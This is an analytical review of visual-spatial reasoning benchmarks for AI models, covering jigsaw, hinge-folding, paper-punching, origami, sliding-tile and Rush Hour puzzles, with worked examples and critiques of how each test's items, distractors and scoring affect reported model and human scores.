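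The tabs and blanks narrow the possible arrangements, but they can't make the solution unique on the larger grids. All tabs in a puzzle have the same form, so an interior piece has only 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of tabs and blanks. An 8×8 puzzle has 36 interior pieces, so some must share a combination, and two such pieces can swap places with every edge still fitting. As proof that each solution is unique, Li and colleagues cite a conventional solver that recovers every puzzle from the edge types alone. The proof fails because edge types can't determine which of two matching pieces goes where. Only the picture can make the solution unique, and it may not do so where pieces look alike, as in a clear sky. This ambiguity probably accounts for little of the drop in models' scores, but 100% may be out of reach on some large puzzles.

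GPT-5.5 placed 69.65% of the pieces correctly on 4×4 grids and completed 26.40% of the puzzles. On 8×8 grids it placed 4.37% correctly, close to the 1.56% expected from random placement, and on 12×12 grids it was at chance. The other models Li and colleagues tested without special training, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.2, placed between 6.6% and 12% correctly even on 4×4 grids, where chance is 6.25%.

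Random placement is a very weak comparison, though. Consider a solver that looks only at the flat edges. The pieces are upright, so a piece with flat top and left edges must go in the top left corner, and the solver gets all 4 corners right. It knows which side each border piece belongs to but not the order. When pieces go into the same number of slots at random, one on average lands in its own slot, however many there are. That adds 1 correct piece for each of the four sides and 1 for the interior:

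4 + 4 + 1 = 9 correct pieces, or 9/N² of an N×N puzzle

| Grid | Random placement | Flat edges only | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | Gemma3-12B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 6.25% | 56.25% | 69.65% | 97.28% | 97.82% |
| 8×8 | 1.56% | 14.06% | 4.37% | 27.34% | 33.58% |
| 12×12 | 0.69% | 6.25% | 0.67% | 3.44% | 4.57% |
| 16×16 | 0.39% | 3.52% | Not tested | 0.40% | 0.35% |

On the 4×4 grid, GPT-5.5 placed about 11 of the 16 pieces, 2 more than the flat-edge solver. That margin is much less impressive than 70% against 6%. On the 8×8 grid it placed fewer than 3 of the 64 pieces, so it wasn't even using the flat edges consistently. The picture grows with the grid, so each piece stays about 180 to 200 pixels wide, but perception could still be the problem if a model shrinks large pictures before processing them.

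Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on 6,500 puzzles of all four sizes. Both models almost solved the 4×4 grid, which shows that the task is learnable. They also beat the flat-edge solver on the 8×8 grid. Gemma3-12B correctly placed 21.41% of the interior pieces there, where random order would give about 3%, so it had learned to use something besides the border. On 12×12 grids, both models scored below the flat-edge solver.

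To see what the models relied on, Li and colleagues made a version of the 4×4 puzzles with plain rectangular pieces. GPT-5.5's accuracy dropped from 69.65% to 23.90%, Gemma3-12B's from 97.82% to 13.78% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 97.28% to 10.00%. They conclude that the models depended mostly on the geometry of the edges. That seems right, but rectangular cuts remove the flat border as a clue along with the tabs, and the border alone is enough to score 56%, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was matching tabs to blanks. The fine-tuned models had also never trained on rectangular pieces, so unfamiliar pictures may account for some of their drop.

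Li and colleagues attribute the collapse on larger grids to a limit of current architectures. Their main evidence is a second training run for Qwen3-VL-8B, on 20,000 puzzles with extra weight on the larger grids. Accuracy fell at every size, including a sharp drop to 56.40% on the 4×4 grid. The model had already learned to solve 4×4 puzzles, so poor tuning could just as easily explain the drop, and the run is weak evidence of an architectural limit.

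When Li and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B the positions of 60 of the 64 pieces as hints, it placed 25% of the last four correctly, the same as random ordering. For GPT-5.5 they report 25% in the text and 2.50% in a table. The smallest puzzle has more than four pieces, and the fine-tuned model had nearly mastered it, so the number of open choices can't fully explain its failure on large grids.

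### Turning the hinges of a chain

In hinge folding, the picture shows a row of shapes joined by hinges on the left and a silhouette on the right. Turning a hinge rotates all the shapes to its right anticlockwise as one piece, by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and leaves the shapes to its left in place. (One passage by Zeller and colleagues gives steps of 45 degrees, but the generator and the instructions to the models use 90.) The generator builds a chain of identical or varied shapes, picks random angles, and checks that the folded chain leaves a minimum area visible. An answer looks like "A 90, B 90, C 180", and a program carries out the turns and accepts any answer that produces the silhouette.

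The order of the turns makes no difference, although the instructions call the answer a sequence. For example, three unit squares sit in a row, with hinge A at (1,1), the top corner between the left and middle squares, and hinge B at (2,1), the top corner between the middle and right squares. Both hinges turn by 90 degrees. The table gives the lower-left corner of each square.

| | Left square | Middle square | Right square |
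|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) |
| After A | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,2) |
| After A, then B | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,2) |
| After B | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,1) |
| After B, then A | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,2) |

The squares end up in the same places whichever hinge turns first. If A turns first, the middle and right squares swing upward and hinge B moves to (1,2), where the right square then turns around it. If B turns first, the right square swings up beside the middle one, and both then turn around A.

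This holds for any shapes and any angles. If A has already turned, turning B at its new position has the same effect as undoing A's turn, turning B at its original position and then redoing A's turn. Undoing A's turn cancels the original one, so the result is the same as turning B first and then A. With more hinges, the same argument lets the solver swap any two neighbouring turns in the list, and so put the turns in any order.

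The argument relies on shapes being able to pass through each other, as they can in MentisOculi. The benchmark has no rules about collisions, and folded shapes may also lie on top of one another because the generator requires only a minimum visible area. In the row of squares, a 270-degree turn puts a square exactly over its left neighbour, which would be impossible with wooden squares on a table.

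If collisions don't matter, the answer is a set of angles, one for each hinge, and the order of the turns is irrelevant. This weakens the claim that the task tests sequential manipulation, where each step should build on the last, because no turn makes another possible or impossible in the way that moving a parked car does. A weaker dependence remains, because the position of the square on the right depends on the angles at both hinges. A solver therefore can't locate a shape in the silhouette without accounting for all the shapes to its left. Someone could do this by imagining the chain fold one hinge at a time, but could equally start with the fixed shape, find its neighbour in the silhouette, read off the angle between them and move along the chain, without ever using a half-folded chain.

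To make the order of turns matter, a designer could treat the shapes as solid. The program would have to check for collisions throughout each turn, not just at the end, and keep only puzzles that can be solved in some orders but jam in others. Solving them would then require planning as well as folding.

A chain with n hinges allows 3ⁿ answers if every hinge turns: 3 for one hinge, 9 for two and 243 for five. A random guess can be right slightly more often than 1 time in 3ⁿ, because different sets of angles sometimes give the same silhouette. In the row of squares, turning both hinges by 180 degrees puts the middle square above the left one, and the right square covers the left one. Turning A by 180 and B by 270 also puts the middle square above the left one, but the right square covers the middle one. Both silhouettes are two squares high and one square wide, so 2 of the 9 answers are correct.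 Whether such an item gets into the benchmark depends on how much of the chain has to stay visible. A script that compared answers with a single stored solution would mark one of the two wrong, which is a good reason to score answers by carrying out the turns instead.

Zeller and colleagues have the least data on this puzzle for models that generate images. They counted a unified model's answer only if the model had produced images while working on it. Gemini 3 Pro Image, the version of Gemini 3 that generates images, had up to nine attempts but still gave no usable answer on 50% to 80% of the hinge items, depending on the level. Each level has 30 items, so each of the model's hinge scores is based on 6 to 15 puzzles, and one puzzle can change a score by 7 to 17 percentage points. The researchers found that including the model's answers without images barely changed the results, which makes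 selection bias less likely but doesn't make the scores for answers with images more precise.

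## Folding and punching paper

The order in which paper is folded can change the result, because each fold changes what the next one moves, and the final punch goes through every layer under it. The order makes no difference when a solver turns the hinges of a chain.

Models' scores on this puzzle vary widely between benchmarks. On the printed test in VisFactor, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of the items and university students solved 63.3%. On the image items in *MentalBlackboard*, a benchmark by Nilay Yilmaz and colleagues, the best model solved about 10%. Most of that gap comes from which models the researchers tested and what they counted as a right answer, but differences between the puzzles also matter.

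### Undoing the folds

Put an 8×8 sheet on a grid with its bottom left corner at (0, 0), so that the point (1, 2) is one unit from the left edge and two from the bottom. Every fold has a crease, and the paper on one side of the crease flips over onto the other side. A point (a, b) on the moving side lands on its mirror image:

| Crease | Where (a, b) lands |
|---|---|
| Vertical, x = c | (2c − a, b) |
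| Horizontal, y = c | (a, 2c − b) |
| Rising diagonal, y = x + c | (b − c, a + c) |
| Falling diagonal, y = −x + c | (c − b, c − a) |

Unfolding uses the same reflections in reverse order. The solver starts with the punch and the last fold, then works back:

1. Reflect every hole across the crease. Each hole now has two candidate positions, the old one and its mirror image.
2. Keep a candidate only if there was paper at that spot just before the fold.
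3. Go to the previous fold and repeat until the sheet is flat.

Suppose someone folds the right half over the left, along x = 4, then the top half over the bottom, along y = 4, and punches a hole at (1, 2). Undoing the second fold reflects the hole across y = 4 to (1, 6). Both points lie in the left half of the square, which the paper covered before that fold. Undoing the first fold reflects them across x = 4 to (7, 2) and (7, 6), which are also on the sheet. The holes are therefore at (1, 2), (1, 6), (7, 2) and (7, 6).

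If only the right-hand strip of a fresh sheet is folded, along x = 6, a punch at (1, 2) makes one hole, because its mirror image, (11, 2), is three units beyond the edge of the sheet. A punch at (5, 2) would also go through the strip and leave a second hole at (7, 2). A solver who doubles the holes for every fold gets the first sheet right but wrongly predicts two holes for the punch at (1, 2) in this one.

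Step 2 refers to the paper just before the fold, which may cover less than the full square. Suppose the right half is folded over the left, the right edge of the result is folded inward along x = 3, and a hole is punched at (1, 2). The mirror image across x = 3 is (5, 2). That point is inside the original square, but the paper reached only x = 4 before the second fold, so the candidate fails. Undoing the first fold adds (7, 2), making two holes. A solver who checked only against the original square would keep (5, 2) and count four holes.

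Diagonal folds are worse because they leave uneven layers. Folding the top right corner onto the bottom left leaves a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 8). If the left part of the triangle is then folded over the right, along x = 4, a punch at (5, 4) goes through only the flap, because the triangle underneath doesn't extend that far. Unfolding the flap moves the hole to (3, 4). Undoing the diagonal fold adds a second hole at (4, 5), so the open sheet has two holes, neither of them at (5, 4).

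Yilmaz and colleagues give this pair of folds as an example of where models go wrong. On about 13% of the 900 problems in their video version of the puzzle, o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, added holes where there was no layer to punch. Claude Opus 4.1 did so on about 17%.

Huang and colleagues' VisFactor generator randomly chooses a horizontal, vertical or diagonal crease, keeps the side nearer the centre of the sheet still and reflects the other side. After each fold it updates the paper's outline, creases and holes, so it can always check whether a spot has paper.

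Folding a flap over the sheet or behind it gives the same holes, since the punch goes through every layer, but the direction can still affect a model's performance. When Yilmaz and colleagues showed 180 videos of paper folding away from the viewer, Claude Opus 4.1 named the right unfolding steps 6.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% on the ordinary videos. The change made little difference to o3's final answers, which were right 11% of the time compared with 8%.

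### Wrong answers that look right

A solver can easily rule out distractors with the wrong number of holes by counting layers. If the answer has four holes and the five options have four, four, four, three and five, counting alone eliminates two options and raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 33%. A solver can also use the placement of the holes. If a sheet is folded in half once from side to side and once from top to bottom, a punch always leaves a hole in every quarter, so any option whose holes are all on one side must be wrong.

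A model that reasons in words is especially likely to accept a rough match. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o worked out that a diagonal fold and one punch leave two holes, placed symmetrically about the crease. It then declared a sheet that fit this description an exact match. The sheet was wrong, which they attribute to a poor sense of proportion. Only a distractor that fits the verbal description can expose this error.

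MentisOculi's distractors have a similar number and placement of holes to the right answer, which makes it harder to find the answer by counting holes or roughly matching their positions. Each distractor must also have at least one hole clearly out of place, so that items don't depend on spotting tiny differences. Zeller and colleagues describe this rule as new. Some items may still be solvable by counting, because the number of holes only has to be similar, not the same.

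Similar distractors can also reveal the answer. Suppose a designer made four distractors from a four-hole answer by moving a different hole in each. The right sheet would share three holes with each distractor, 12 in all. Each distractor would share three with the right sheet and two with each of the other distractors, nine in all. A solver could then find the answer by picking the sheet most like the others, without looking at the folds. MentisOculi's generator samples whole patterns, which may avoid this problem. Showing a model the five sheets without the folding sequence would test whether it does.

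VisFactor relies mainly on scoring to guard against shortcuts. Huang and colleagues explain how their generator computes the right pattern but give no rule for making the wrong ones. The model judges each of five sheets in a separate yes-or-no question and must get all five right, so a model with a rough idea of the holes can't simply choose the nearest sheet. This scoring doesn't make up for weak distractors, because a solver could still reject every sheet with the wrong number of holes by counting.

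*Paper Folding Puzzles* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four answer options and cut-outs of different shapes instead of round holes. Some distractors change the axis of a fold, which works well because they show what a solver who misread the fold would expect to see. Other distractors change the number of cut-outs, which a solver can catch by counting.

### Why the scores differ so much

The four tests share a basic task but differ in almost everything else. The table gives a representative result for each.

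| Test | Folds | Answer | Chance score | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisFactor, printed items | Up to 3 | Five yes-or-no judgments, all correct | 3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80% | 63% |
| MentisOculi, level 5 | 5 | One of five sheets | 20% | All at or below chance | Not tested |
| *MentalBlackboard*, image items | Up to 4, some with rotations | Full description of every hole | Near 0% | o3, 10% | 75%, on easier items |
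| Zhou and colleagues, forward items | Up to 3, plus corner folds | One of four sheets | 25% | Doubao 1.6 Flash and GLM-4.1V, 42% | 73% |

Comparing the scores of models run on more than one test helps separate differences between models from differences between tests. The models of early 2025 did badly on all of these tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 5% on VisFactor's printed items (one out of 20), which is consistent with its 10% on MentalBlackboard. GPT-4o scored 0% on VisFactor and 0.3% on MentalBlackboard's images. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 5% on VisFactor and 32% on the forward items of Zhou and colleagues, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

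On the same 20 VisFactor items, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% three months later. Neither model appears in the results of MentalBlackboard or Zhou and colleagues. The disagreement between 80% and 10% is therefore mostly due to comparing a model from February 2026 with one from April 2025. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in the same week as Gemini 3.1 Pro and got none of the 20 items right, so release date doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will score.

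Gemini 3.1 Pro got 16 of the 20 items right, and the students' average works out to between 12 and 13. That gap could easily be luck, so it is safer to conclude that the model is in the students' range than that it is better than them at this puzzle.

GPT-5.1's results also depend on the test. It scored 25% on VisFactor and 0.3% on MentalBlackboard's images, and on MentisOculi it couldn't reliably beat chance even with a single fold. The MentisOculi and VisFactor results conflict less than they seem to. MentisOculi has 30 items per level and a chance score of 20%, so a model needs about 11 right answers before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. A model that could solve 15% of the items and guessed the rest would average fewer than 10. On VisFactor, guessing would yield less than one right answer in 20 items, so five right answers are clear evidence of some ability.

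Reasoning effort may also explain part of the difference. GPT-5.1 solved none of VisFactor's paper-folding items with reasoning turned off, 10% with low effort and 25% with high effort. Zeller and colleagues found no reliable gain from a larger reasoning budget on MentisOculi. Both findings rest on small numbers of items.

### What MentalBlackboard asks for

MentalBlackboard has no answer options, which lets Yilmaz and colleagues see how models fail. Its holes come in nine shapes and two sizes, and each can point in one of four directions. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right shape, size, location and direction for every hole.

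This is a much stricter standard than choosing a sheet. On videos with a single vertical fold, o3 named every unfolding step correctly and got every hole's shape, size and location right, but its exact score was 56% because it got some directions wrong. When the paper is unfolded, a triangle pointing left produces a mirror image pointing right, while one pointing up keeps its direction. The same answers would have earned full marks in a test with round holes, which have no direction.

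Direction also distorts the comparison between text and pictures. The text version shows the paper as a grid of symbols and leaves out direction. In this version o3 solved 25% of the items, compared with 10% of the same items as images. When Yilmaz and colleagues rescored the image answers without direction, o3 rose to 19%, so more than half of the gap came from the scoring. Claude Opus 4.1's results are better evidence that seeing is the bottleneck, since it scored 17% on text and only 4% on images even without direction.

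The models also didn't have to find the punch. The researchers gave each starting hole's details in the prompt and numbered the regions of the paper in the picture, because early trials showed that models often misjudged where a mark was and which way it pointed. So the low scores can't come from misreading the punch's position, although the models could still misread the folds.

The other main source of difficulty is rotation. In five of the nine types of prediction problem, the folded sheet turns by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the answer has to describe the sheet in its new position. Suppose someone folds the right half of the 8×8 sheet over the left and then gives it a quarter turn anticlockwise. The vertical crease is now horizontal, so a punch at (1, 2) makes a second hole at (1, 6). A solver who forgot the turn would reflect across the old crease and put the second hole at (7, 2).

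In the single-fold videos, o3 identified the right unfolding step for 91% of horizontal folds and all of the vertical ones. With a rotation added, these figures fell to 29% and 38%. The other three tests leave the sheet in place between folds, so a low score on MentalBlackboard partly reflects difficulty tracking rotation, which they don't measure.

On MentalBlackboard problems with at most two steps, people got 75% right in each of the three formats, based on 16 answers per format. On problems of this kind, o3 solved 22% from images and 41% from text. The gap between people and o3 is large enough to be credible for images despite the small human sample, but it is much less certain for text.

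Yilmaz and colleagues also tried a task in which the model sees one complete example, with folds, punch and result, and then the same folds with one property of the hole changed. o3 solved 71.6% of these problems. The researchers take this as a sign that models can transfer spatial information when they don't have to fold anything mentally. This is convincing when the hole's size or shape changes, because the model can copy the change to the result. But if the hole moves, the model has to infer from the example how the folds reflect positions. Models found changes in location and direction harder than changes in size and shape.

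### Folds, and the choice of items

Scores in VisFactor clearly fall as the number of folds rises. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on easy items from the generator, 80% on items like those in the printed test and 40% on hard ones with up to five folds. Zeller and colleagues report that every model was at or below chance on MentisOculi's level 5 items, which all have exactly five folds. The two results don't conflict, because VisFactor's hard set also includes items with fewer folds and GPT-5.5 is several months newer than the models Zeller and colleagues tested. None of the four papers tests a model newer than GPT-5.5. Given how quickly the Gemini scores rose, current models may well do better.

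The pattern is less clear in the results of Zhou and colleagues. People scored 85% with one fold, 80.5% with two and 67.5% with three. Zhou and colleagues write that the best models followed a similar trend, but GLM-4.1V, one of the two top scorers, rose from 38% with one fold to 45.5% with two and 48% with three. Doubao 1.6 Flash also scored slightly higher with three folds than with one. If a model's score doesn't fall as the folding gets harder, its errors may come from something other than folding, such as misreading the size or shape of a cut-out. Zhou and colleagues list such misreading as one of the models' two main problems.

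The researchers found that people beat models by more than 30 percentage points, but they had removed questions that people found too hard and deliberately favoured ones that were easy for people and difficult for current models. This selection would have produced a gap even if the two groups had been closer on a random set of puzzles. The researchers also reported the best of three runs for most models, which raised those models' scores a little and so narrowed the gap.

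The forward items are confusingly called "single-step reasoning" because the model answers one question about the final result, though an item can have three folds. In the "multi-step" items, the model has to say which of four steps doesn't occur in a folding sequence. On these, o4-mini scored 41% and people scored 86.5%. Two further tasks involve folding flat patterns into cubes and unfolding them, with no cutting. The best models scored about 30% on these, and people scored over 80%. An average over all five tasks would therefore be a poor measure of performance on paper punching.

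### From the holes back to the folds

A designer can also reverse the puzzle by showing the finished sheet and asking how to make it. In MentalBlackboard's planning task, the model receives a picture of the unfolded sheet, a text description of its holes and the number of folds. It must give the folds and up to two starting holes.

A puzzle can have many correct answers. Folding right over left and then top over bottom can produce holes at (1, 2), (1, 6), (7, 2) and (7, 6), but so can seven other sequences, because the solver can fold either way across each crease and take the creases in either order. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore run each answer in the program that made the puzzles and compare the resulting holes with the target. They specify the number of folds because a solver could otherwise make the same pattern with a single fold, by folding right over left and punching at both (1,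 2) and (1, 6).

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, solving 10% of the 400 problems, and o3 solved 9.5%. Claude's score fell from 23% with one fold to 13% with two, 4% with three and 0% with four. The models' most common error was to produce too few holes, whereas they tended to produce too many when predicting the result. Yilmaz and colleagues found that models often used fewer folds than required or specified folds that were physically impossible.

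Zhou and colleagues gave models a similar task, but with four folding sequences to choose from. The best model, o4-mini, scored 38%, almost four times the top score on MentalBlackboard's version. Much of that difference comes from guessing. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four at random, a score of 38% means it knew about 17% of the answers. Zhou and colleagues' items also have only one or two folds, so the two results may reflect a similar ability to plan folds in 2025 models.

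People scored 88% on these reverse items, compared with 73% on the forward ones, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that people are especially good at working out a pattern's origin. Only the forward set includes three-fold puzzles, but this explains little of the difference, because people's forward score would still be only about 75% with the same mix of items as the reverse set. Most of the gap comes from corner folds, where people scored 92% in reverse and 60% forward. They scored 92% in reverse and 85% forward with one fold, and 79% in reverse and 80.5% forward with two, so the advantage of working backward is far from general.

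### Origami

Two benchmarks use origami without any punching, and the model has to work out what shape the paper takes. None of the punching tests cover this, because a punched sheet always ends up flat again.

*GamiBench* (2025) uses crease patterns, which are flat diagrams of all the folds in an origami model. Solvers must identify the three-dimensional shape a pattern produces and how that shape looks from different viewpoints. Some patterns are impossible to fold, so solvers must also notice when creases contradict each other. Punching puzzles don't test this because their generators make only valid folds.

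*ORIGAMISPACE* (2025) adds the folding process and the mathematical rules that a crease pattern must obey. In its hardest task, the model writes a complete crease pattern as code, which a program can then check. This resembles MentalBlackboard's planning task more than choosing a sheet, but the model produces a whole design instead of a few folds.

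## Planning moves with sliding tiles and parked cars

In the two remaining MentisOculi tasks, the sliding puzzle and the Rush Hour parking lot, the solver has to find the moves, which most paper-folding puzzles do not require.

In both puzzles, each possible arrangement of the pieces is a state. Drawing the states as dots and the legal moves between them as arrows gives a state graph. Solving either puzzle means finding a route from the starting state to one that meets the goal.

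Breadth-first search, which solved the grid maze, works on any state graph. It explores states in order of their distance from the start, so the first solution it finds is a shortest one. MentisOculi uses the length of that solution as the item's level.

### A parking lot with five arrangements

Here is a small lot, four squares by four, with the exit at the right-hand end of the second row:

. . . .

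R R A .

. . A .

. . B B

Each vehicle moves only along its own length and, as in MentisOculi, keeps going until it touches something. The red car, R, can't leave because A is in the way. If A slides up, it stops at the top edge and still covers the second row, so it has to go down, but B is in the way.

A program doesn't need that insight. It tries every legal move, notes the new arrangements, and repeats:

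| Moves made | New arrangement | How to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The starting position | |
| 1 | A at the top, B on the right | A up |
| 1 | A in the middle, B on the left | B left |
| 2 | A at the top, B on the left | A up and B left, in either order |
| 2 | A at the bottom, B on the left | B left, A down |
| 3 | Red car out | B left, A down, R right |

The shortest solution has three moves, so this would be a level 3 item. The search has also covered the whole graph, because only five arrangements are possible before the red car leaves.

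Because vehicles slide until they hit something, a move can't always be undone. In the ordinary game a car can stop anywhere, so a player can reverse every move. Here, once A has slid to the bottom, sending it back up takes it all the way to the top, past where it started. A designer therefore can't safely build a puzzle by making random legal moves from a solved lot, since there may be no way back to the solved position. Zeller and colleagues place the vehicles first and then search for a solution.

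The length of a solution also depends on what counts as a move. The hardest starting position on the 6×6 board of the commercial Rush Hour game takes 93 moves if each square a car travels counts as one move, but only 51 if a slide of any length counts as one move. Levels from two benchmarks can be compared by solution length only if both benchmarks count moves the same way.

Some designers set the level without looking for a shortest solution. *Ascending the Infinite Ladder* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests models on cutting, rotating and colouring shapes and on turning a Rubik's Cube. Its program picks operations at random, and the level is how many it picks. But the operations can cancel out. Turning one face of the cube clockwise and then anticlockwise leaves the cube as it was, so an item labelled as two steps may need none. This level is an upper limit on the number of steps an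 item needs, whereas breadth-first search gives the exact number.

### Why half of all tile arrangements are out of reach

The eight tiles and the blank of a 3×3 sliding puzzle can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, but only half of these arrangements, 181,440, can be solved.

To see why, number the tiles and read them row by row, skipping the blank. Count the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one. The count is zero on the solved board. Sliding a tile sideways doesn't change the reading order, so the count stays the same. Sliding a tile up or down moves it past exactly two others, which changes the count by 2, by −2 or not at all. The count is therefore always even.

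For example, if tile 6 slides down into the empty corner of the solved board, the order becomes 1 2 3 4 5 7 8 6, and two pairs are out of order, 7 before 6 and 8 before 6. If only tiles 1 and 2 have swapped places, one pair is out of order, and no sequence of moves can solve the board. The mathematicians Johnson and Story showed in 1879 that a player can solve every board with an even number of out-of-order pairs. On a 4×4 board, a vertical slide carries a tile past three others, so the rule also depends on which row the blank is in. Half of all arrangements are again out of reach, which leaves about 10 trillion that can be solved.

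A generator that placed the tiles at random would therefore make an unsolvable puzzle half the time. MentisOculi's sliding puzzle builds on the code of *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2024), which avoids this in two ways. It can place the tiles at random and, if the count is odd, swap two of them to make it even. Or it can start from the solved picture and make random legal moves, which always gives a solvable puzzle because a player can reverse every slide. De Oliveira and colleagues used only the first method in their experiments because scrambling by legal moves is slow on large boards.

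Zeller and colleagues instead scramble a solved board, which suits short puzzles. A random arrangement of a 3×3 board is typically more than 20 moves from the solution, while a board scrambled with five moves is at most five away. It can be closer because random moves sometimes undo earlier ones. If the blank starts in the centre, for example, the second random move undoes the first a third of the time. The program therefore finds and records the shortest solution after scrambling.

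*Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) draws its 3×3 boards from a pool of solvable states and makes its 4×4 boards by scrambling backward from the goal. The generator finds the shortest solution to every board and keeps those with solutions of a suitable length.

### Where the blank goes

In many sliding puzzles, the blank is in the bottom right corner of the solved board. Zeller and colleagues let the solved board have its blank anywhere, because a fixed corner would allow shortcuts.

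With the shortcut, a solver on a 3×3 board could get every one-move (level 1) item right and, on average, three-quarters of the two-move (level 2) items, without looking at the photograph. After a one-move scramble, the blank is next to its corner, and the answer is to move it back. After a two-move scramble, there are four possible boards. In two of them the blank is at the far end of an edge, and only one two-move route leads back. In the other two it is in the centre, and only one of the two shortest routes back is right. When the blank can belong anywhere, the solver has to see which part of the picture is missing.

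### What a photograph adds to numbered tiles

If the puzzle is a cut-up photograph, the solver must first work out where each tile belongs, for example by seeing that a strip of fur continues into a paw. The search for moves is then the same as in the numbered puzzle.

De Oliveira and colleagues built a version of the sliding-tile puzzle to separate recognizing the picture from planning the moves. They keep the rules the same and vary the number of different photographs. Programs that learn by trial and error from rewards needed more practice as the pool of photographs grew, and those that had mastered the training photographs failed on new ones. This is good evidence that recognizing the picture is a difficulty in its own right, though it may be much smaller for language models already trained on huge numbers of images.

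In MentisOculi's sliding-tile puzzles, the photograph is usually almost intact. A one-move scramble displaces a single tile next to the blank, so the solver has to decide which of the blank's two to four neighbours belongs in the gap. Five moves on a 3×3 board leave at least three of the eight tiles in place. Solving these puzzles takes much less work than assembling a jigsaw from shuffled pieces. A model that fails at level 1 has failed to identify the misplaced tile, since there is nothing to plan.

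Photographs can create ambiguity when several tiles look alike. Parity prevents this if only two tiles match, because swapping them and leaving everything else in place would make the count odd. It can happen with three. Moving the blank once around a 2×2 block takes four moves and shifts the other three tiles in the block around by one place, so if all three show clear sky, the picture still looks finished. A board three moves from the true solution could then be one move from a picture that looks just as good, and its level would be wrong. This should be rare with ordinary photographs, and a program could check for it by comparing the tiles.

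*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) has 54 puzzles that use plain coloured tiles on a 3×3 board instead of a photograph. Its instructions name each move by the direction the tile travels, whereas the MentisOculi instructions use the direction the blank travels, so a tile sliding down is "down" in UniG2U-Bench and "up" in MentisOculi. A model that finds the right route but mixes up the convention gets every direction backward.

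### Cars at odd angles

In the commercial Rush Hour game, cars sit on a grid, so "red car, row 3, columns 1 and 2" fully describes a car's position. A model can copy the whole board into text and search for a solution using that text, as models did with MazeBench. For this reason, MentisOculi places its cars at odd angles and off any grid.

To make a parking lot, Zeller and colleagues' generator picks an exit and puts the red car on the opposite side. Depending on the level, it puts up to two cars in the red car's path. It then adds more cars and fixed obstacles at random, favoring positions that hem in the cars blocking the red one. Breadth-first search confirms that the puzzle can be solved and finds the shortest solution.

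One lot is 10 units wide, with an exit in the bottom edge. The red car is near the top, facing away from the exit. It is 0.90 units wide and needs a clear lane from x = 4.06 to x = 4.96. Cars B and C lie across the lane, both tilted by 30 degrees.

Car B is 2.00 units long and 0.90 wide, with its centre in the middle of the lane. Because it is tilted, it spans x = 3.42 to x = 5.60. It would have to slide about 1.8 units along its own axis, in either direction, to clear the lane. Going backward, it hits car E after about 0.6 units and still blocks the lane. Going forward, it has about 3.4 units of room before it hits a fixed obstacle. Car C can also clear the lane by going forward. The solution is therefore to move B forward, then C forward, then the red car backward through the exit.

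Copying this lot into a grid would not preserve how far B can slide before it touches E, and the solution depends on that distance. A solver working in text needs each car's centre, size and angle, and then some trigonometry. A person looking at the picture can see at a glance that E is in the way.

The design is less effective if a solver writes down which cars block which instead of copying their positions. For this lot, the solver only needs to note that B and C block the red car, that E stops B from backing out, and that both B and C can get clear by going forward. Planning is then almost trivial, and the first two moves can come in either order. Reading those facts off the picture still takes accurate spatial judgment, so the item does test perception of geometry, but it is a weaker test of whether the solver can keep an image in mind and update it after every move. To test that, designers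 need parking lots where moving one car changes what another can do in ways the starting picture doesn't show.

Continuous positions also create borderline cases, in which one car gets past another by only a few pixels. To avoid these, Zeller and colleagues rerun each solution with slightly larger cars and discard the puzzle if the red car no longer reaches the exit. This removes puzzles whose correct solution looks as if it would fail, but not those where a wrong solution looks as if it would work because a gap is only slightly too narrow. Repeating the search with slightly smaller cars, and discarding any puzzle that then has a shorter solution, would remove many of those.

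Levels don't capture how the puzzle looks either. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to redraw visual puzzles in other styles with the same layout, then gave the new pictures to Veo 3.1, the Google video model that Zeller and colleagues had also tested. One successful version of Rush Hour turned the parking lot into an anodized metal puzzle box. Restyling reduced errors across a wide range of tasks, although reporting the best of 20 styles for each task somewhat inflates the gains. The same moves solve the puzzle in every style, so changes in the score come from how well the model handles the picture.

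### What complexity theory says about short puzzles

Computer scientists have proved that both puzzles are hard in general, though that may not be why models do badly on them. In 2002 Gary Flake and Eric Baum showed that deciding whether a Rush Hour puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete when the board can be any size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into a Rush Hour puzzle. A fast method for solving all Rush Hour puzzles would therefore give a fast method for the whole class, and nobody has found one.

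Daniel Ratner and Manfred Warmuth proved that finding a shortest solution to an n×n sliding-tile puzzle is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the solution does not have to be the shortest, fast methods can find one for any solvable board, however large.

These theorems describe how the work grows with the size of the board, so they have almost no bearing on a small board with a five-move solution. On a 3×3 board, a program can list all 181,440 reachable states, and none is more than 31 moves from the goal. If the blank starts in the centre, only 69 states can be reached within five moves, including the starting one.

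The search space for parking lots is a bit larger. The lot with cars B and C has six vehicles that can each go forward or backward, so there are at most 12 choices per move and at most 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences of five moves. A program can try all of them very quickly, and breadth-first search tries far fewer because it skips arrangements it has already seen. The amount of computation required therefore doesn't explain why a model fails a five-move item.

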